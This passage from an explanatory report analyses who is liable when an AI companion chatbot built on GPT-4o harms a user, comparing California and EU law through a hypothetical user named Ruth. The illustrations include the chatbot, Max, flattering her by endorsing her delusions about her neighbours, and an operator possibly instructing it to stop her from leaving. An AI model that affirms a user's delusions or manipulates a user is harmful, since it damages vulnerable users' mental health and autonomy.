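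AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame one another. For example, OpenAI could blame the service's prompt, and the service could blame OpenAI's training. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar position on computer hacking in August 2026. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, the court held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. The page adds that the hard part is working out which person.

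### The companion-chatbot law, SB 243

California's SB 243, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. As enacted, it covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service.

The law places its duties on the operator, the person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Ruth's service is clearly an operator. OpenAI supplied the model but did not offer her that platform, and Microsoft's connection to her would be no closer. The definition could also cover a general chat site such as gpt4oll if the site remembers its users, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how the site advertises it.

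An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. Users the operator knows are minors get further protections, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break.

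Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If Ruth's service had no crisis procedure, she would have a good argument that it broke the law, but she would still have to link her injury to the missing procedure. The law would help her much less with Max's false agreement about the neighbours, because it has no general rule against encouraging an adult's delusions.

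SB 243 therefore covers some of what OpenAI's contracts don't, whichever model the service uses. But a small operator abroad may ignore it, and Ruth might never find out who runs the site.

### Who ends up paying

OpenAI could use the indemnity in its standard agreement to pass the cost of Ruth's claim on to the service, but that wouldn't reduce what OpenAI owes her.

Suppose a jury awards Ruth $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $1 million for suffering. The jury finds the service 70% at fault and OpenAI 30%, and the service has no money. In a California negligence case, each defendant is liable for all of the financial losses but only for its own share of the damages for suffering. OpenAI would therefore pay $400,000 plus $300,000, or $700,000, and Ruth would not receive the remaining $700,000.

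Strict liability could produce a different result. California appeals courts have held that companies in the same chain of distribution are each liable for the whole harm from a defective product. If that rule applied to a model and the app built on it, OpenAI would owe Ruth the full $1.4 million. This is much of what is at stake in the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product.

In both cases, OpenAI could demand reimbursement from the service under the indemnity, but the indemnity is worthless if the service is bankrupt and uninsured. It might also fail because California courts can be reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence. An earlier version of OpenAI's business terms gave the party paying the indemnity sole control of the defence, which, taken literally, would have put a two-person start-up in charge of OpenAI's case about the safety of GPT-4o.

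If OpenAI escaped liability and the service had no money, Ruth could try to sue the service's owners personally. Courts rarely allow this, and owning a small company that runs out of money is not enough to make someone liable. Under the Florida test in Garcia, owners are liable only if they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it for an improper purpose and caused the injury by doing so.

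The prospect of a lawsuit may affect a wrapper more than any final judgment. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that AI companies can face heavy costs before trial, including the cost of producing records of design decisions and internal tests, even when they win. OpenAI can afford these costs, but a service with a few hundred subscribers might have to close. To help ensure that companion services can pay what they owe under an indemnity, a developer could require them to carry insurance, and an insurer might then require a crisis procedure before offering cover.

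### When the service sold a different model

Suppose Ruth's service had secretly switched Max to a cheap open-weight model in May. OpenAI would then have supplied nothing she used after that, and her claim against it would shrink or disappear. The service might still be liable for the new model's behaviour. Ruth would therefore need to know which model had answered her to be sure whom to sue.

Her own chat history couldn't prove it. The service's bills and request records would be better evidence, but OpenAI keeps API logs for at most 30 days by default, so much of its record could be gone by the time she found a lawyer. The lawyer would want to demand as soon as possible that both companies preserve their records.

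The switch would also give Ruth a consumer claim that doesn't depend on injury to her health. American states ban deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against them nationally. Under California's unfair competition law, a customer who lost money because of a false advertisement can sue to get it back. If Ruth paid $28 a month for five months for a model she wasn't getting, a court might order the seller to refund the full $140, or only the difference between what she paid and what the substitute was worth.

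Ruth would have to show that the false name mattered to her. In Garcia, Judge Conway allowed a deception claim over characters that insisted they were real people, because the complaint alleged that Sewell believed them. But the judge noted that the complaint didn't specifically allege that he thought the chatbots posing as therapists were licensed. Ruth could easily show that the name mattered, because she chose the service for GPT-4o. A customer who only wanted a pleasant chatbot would have a weaker case.

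When a deception claim amounts to fraud, federal courts also require the plaintiff to give details, including what the defendant said, when, and how it misled the plaintiff. A dated screenshot of the page that offered GPT-4o would help. The statistical tests could also support the claim, but an expert would have to rule out a hidden prompt or changed settings before telling a jury that the model was different.

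A service might itself have been deceived, for example if it bought access from a relay that switched the model. That would help against an accusation of fraud, but California's false advertising law also covers claims that a seller should have known were untrue. A service that bought GPT-4o at a tenth of the official price and never tested it would have difficulty arguing that it had no reason to suspect a switch.

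Few people would sue over $140, so these claims make most sense as class actions. If 10,000 subscribers each lost that much, their losses would total $1.4 million, enough to interest a lawyer. The service's terms may prevent class actions by requiring individual arbitration. Customers would then have to rely largely on a state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission.

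## Duties and liability under European Union law

If Ruth lived in the European Union, two laws would matter most to her case. The AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2025, sets duties for companies that supply AI and lets regulators punish breaches. It would let her complain to a regulator but doesn't provide for damages. She would seek damages under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers injuries from defective products, including software.

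### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act separates models from the systems built on them. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and a companion app that uses it is an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider of either as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, apart from the provider and importer, who makes a system available in the EU.

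OpenAI is therefore the provider of both GPT-4o and ChatGPT. If a school buys the homework software from the earlier example, the homework company is the provider of that system and the school is a deployer. Ruth is neither, because she talks to Max for personal reasons.

| Intermediary | Likely role | Where the text leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | None for a model it only hosts; provider of any chatbot it sells under its own name | Whether a hosted model with filters attached is already a system |
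| Router | None for a plain connection to models; provider of its own chat page | Whether the connection counts as a system, which would make the router a distributor |
| Wrapper | Provider of a system | Whether a firm that only relabels a finished chatbot has had it "developed" |
| Relay | The same as a router or a wrapper, depending on what it sells | Whether the developer answers for a supply it never authorised |

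Most of the doubt arises because, as the law firm Freshfields notes, the importer and distributor roles apply only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. According to the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A router that sells only an API connection may therefore have no role under the Act.

The law is a little clearer for cloud platforms. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the model's provider. By analogy, OpenAI is still the provider of GPT-4o when Microsoft hosts it on Azure.

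Suppose a developer first supplies a model to a company outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If the company builds the model into an app and sells the app in the EU anyway, under the guidelines the Commission would treat it as the provider of both the model and the app. A two-person start-up could then have to give regulators documents about training it had no part in. This wouldn't happen with GPT-4o, because OpenAI itself sold the model in the EU.

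Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) explains that the member states and the Commission share enforcement. The Commission supervises models. The July 2026 amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose model comes from the same company or group. That includes ChatGPT, but an independent wrapper built on an OpenAI model normally answers to a national authority. A complaint about Max would therefore go to a regulator with no direct power over the model behind him.

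### A new name or purpose

A firm can also become the provider of a system that somebody else built. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a firm the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk systems include those that make important decisions in education or employment.

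If a school started using the homework helper to grade exams, the school would become the provider of that system, because evaluating students' results is a high-risk use. The homework company would no longer be the system's provider, but it would have to give the school technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

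These rules don't apply yet. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

The way a general chat site describes itself may still affect its duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidance under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. Under that guidance, a site that advertises GPT-4o "for everything" might take on duties that it could have avoided with a few sentences in its instructions excluding those uses.

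The AI companion Max is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because companionship isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its operator is still a provider under the Act's general definition, because it built the app and sells it under its own name.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Changing the model itself can make a firm a model provider, with duties to document the model, follow a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (risk that could affect the whole EU market). As an indication, the guidelines treat a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

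Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If a firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) times the number of training tokens. Suppose an operator downloads a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on 30 million tokens of saved GPT-4o conversations would take the operator about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/160,000 of the threshold.

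A system prompt doesn't use any training compute, so a wrapper could rewrite Max's personality every day without becoming a model provider.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a developer's or host's service never holds the weights. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o on Azure might not count as the modifier.

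The Commission chose a relative threshold because larger models need more compute for the same amount of new data, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach it. The threshold spares small firms much paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer and less reliable by training them on only 1,617 conversations. Someone could also train away a model's refusals with far less compute than the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a case as a significant change in risk, but a firm reading the guidelines wouldn't expect it to.

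### What providers must tell firms and users

Model providers must give information to the companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists this information as the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, technical specifications, integration instructions and details about training data. Providers must supply it without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The homework company, for example, could use it to learn which uses OpenAI considers unsuitable.

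The list doesn't include a retirement date or a minimum notice period, so a wrapper that objects to OpenAI's three months' notice for GPT-4o would have to rely on its contract. If OpenAI failed to supply the required documents, the wrapper could use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel covers only breaches of the Act's rules for models, and complainants must identify themselves, which might make a small firm hesitate to report the supplier it depends on.

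Even the duty to supply documents may come too late for GPT-4o. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI plans to shut down the last GPT-4o snapshots in its standard API 200 days before that deadline. If Microsoft keeps to its current schedule, fine-tuned copies on Azure will remain available for 60 days after it. Customers who stay longest with an old model could therefore spend nearly all that time without the information the Act guarantees for newer ones.

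Since 2 August 2026, the provider of an AI system has had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Max's operator therefore has to comply, but OpenAI does not unless it supplies the app. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give AI companions as an example of a covered system. The provider must tell users clearly, no later than the first interaction, unless the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If children are likely to use the product, as with homework software, the notice has to suit them too.

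The duty also seems to cover systems placed on the market before 2 August, although Mayer Brown describes it as applying to those placed on the market after that date. The July amendments gave older systems extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and that extra time ended on 2 December.

Ruth already knew that Max was an AI, so a notice saying so would have done little for her. The disclosure rule doesn't require the operator to say which model is answering, so a service that secretly replaced GPT-4o with another model could still comply. There is also no equivalent of California's requirement that companion services have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

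### Does a retired model have to disappear everywhere?

When OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, the AI Act doesn't require it to remove the model from its API or from Azure too. The Act regulates how companies supply models, and ending supply through one channel for commercial reasons doesn't make the other channels unlawful. OpenAI could stop offering GPT-4o in its own API and let Microsoft keep selling it for years, as long as OpenAI met its duties as the model's provider.

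Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026 but doesn't appear to have ordered any model off the market.

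Unlike OpenAI's own decisions, such a request could close the retirement gap because it could cover the model on every channel. OpenAI would receive the request and would then have to stop its licensed hosts from offering the model. This would work much less well for an open-weight model, since the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

GPT-4o would be an unlikely target for withdrawal under Article 93, which allows the measure where it is "necessary and appropriate" but defines neither word. The Act's concept of systemic risk concerns the most advanced models and effects across the EU, while GPT-4o is an old model with a shrinking group of users, and the harm that critics describe occurs in individual conversations. A national authority could more easily act against a particular companion app, but competing apps could keep using the same model.

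### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law it replaces still covers older products.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by the same date. It is unclear how many of the 27 will meet that deadline. If Ruth's country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Her court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim against the state for the delay.

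The directive treats software as a product, a point American courts still dispute, and its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems people reach through the cloud. But the preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could argue that Max's remarks about the neighbours were information of that kind. Ruth would answer, as in California, that the defect was the software's tendency to endorse delusions. Her argument looks stronger here because the directive expressly names AI systems.

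Ruth's original facts fall under the 1985 law because her service was on the market before December 2026 and she went into hospital in September. That law covers movable goods and electricity and doesn't mention software. She would have to persuade a court that the law covers software, or prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

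This gives older products an odd advantage. A companion service launched in November 2026 could stay under the 1985 law for years if its product never substantially changes, while a competitor launched in January 2027 has to meet the new law.

### Ruth's claim under the new law

Moving Ruth's story forward a year shows how the new directive would work. In this version, an existing Azure customer launches a companion service in January 2027 on its own fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o. Ruth becomes ill that September, a few weeks before Microsoft plans to retire such copies.

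The service is the app's manufacturer. OpenAI could be liable as a component manufacturer if GPT-4o was defective and made the app defective. It would not be liable if the defect came from the app's design or the service's instructions, so the system prompt would matter as much as in California. OpenAI could also argue that the 1985 law still governs GPT-4o because it first sold the model in 2024. Ruth would reply that the defective product is an app launched in 2027. The directive doesn't clearly resolve this, and courts may take years to do so.

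OpenAI might also argue that the service had turned GPT-4o into a different product by fine-tuning it. Under the directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for it. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and increases the risk. A small amount of training could do that. The AI Act's threshold of one third doesn't apply here, since the Commission states that its model guidelines don't cover liability law. But a modification that the manufacturer authorised is still within its control, and OpenAI licensed Microsoft to offer fine-tuning.

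If the service operated from outside the EU, Ruth could sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, but it might have neither. An app that users open in a browser, for example, may have no importer. She could then ask a distributor to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier, and the distributor would become liable if it failed to do so within a month. A router or cloud platform may well count as a distributor under the directive, even if it has no role under the AI Act, because the directive doesn't distinguish models from systems.

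The same rule applies to an online marketplace or app store only if it presents the app in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the store, or a trader under its control, was the supplier. A store that clearly shows the developer's name is probably not liable under this rule.

#### Evidence

Once Ruth shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence. She could ask for the service's prompts and request records and for OpenAI's tests of sycophancy. Disclosure could also help her find out whether she had really been talking to GPT-4o. It must be proportionate, and courts have to protect trade secrets, so she might get less than an American lawyer would obtain before trial. If a defendant fails to hand over what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

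The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and Ruth shows that they are at least likely. The defendants can try to rebut the presumption. Even to get the presumption, she would need good medical evidence about the cause of her psychosis.

Breaching a mandatory safety rule can also create a presumption of defect, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm Ruth suffered. The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Ruth might rely on this ban if the service had told Max to stop her from leaving. A model that merely agrees too much is less likely to fall under the ban, because someone has to show that the manipulation was purposeful.

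#### Terms of service

The waiver that Ruth accepted would not protect anyone from a claim under the directive. A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to an injured person, whether the risk is stated in small print or on a separate page. The 1985 law has a similar rule, and a separate directive on consumer contracts treats terms that exclude a trader's liability for personal injury as potentially unfair. In California, by contrast, the waiver might defeat an ordinary negligence claim.

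The warning could still affect the outcome. A court considers how a company presented a product when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect, and it may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The service could argue that Ruth knew about the risk of dependency, but it would struggle to show that she had knowingly accepted a chatbot that would confirm her delusions.

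The bar protects only the injured person, so OpenAI could still use its indemnity to recover its costs from the service, as far as national law allows.

#### Compensation

The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so Ruth's psychosis qualifies, and she could claim her lost earnings. Compensation for suffering depends on national law. An injured person can claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage, which protects Ruth if the service goes bankrupt.

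Suppose a court awards her €400,000 for financial losses and €100,000 for suffering. If GPT-4o was defective, OpenAI would owe her the full €500,000, even if the service was mostly to blame. In the Californian negligence example, OpenAI owed only half of the award, but that came to $700,000 because the jury awarded much more for her suffering.
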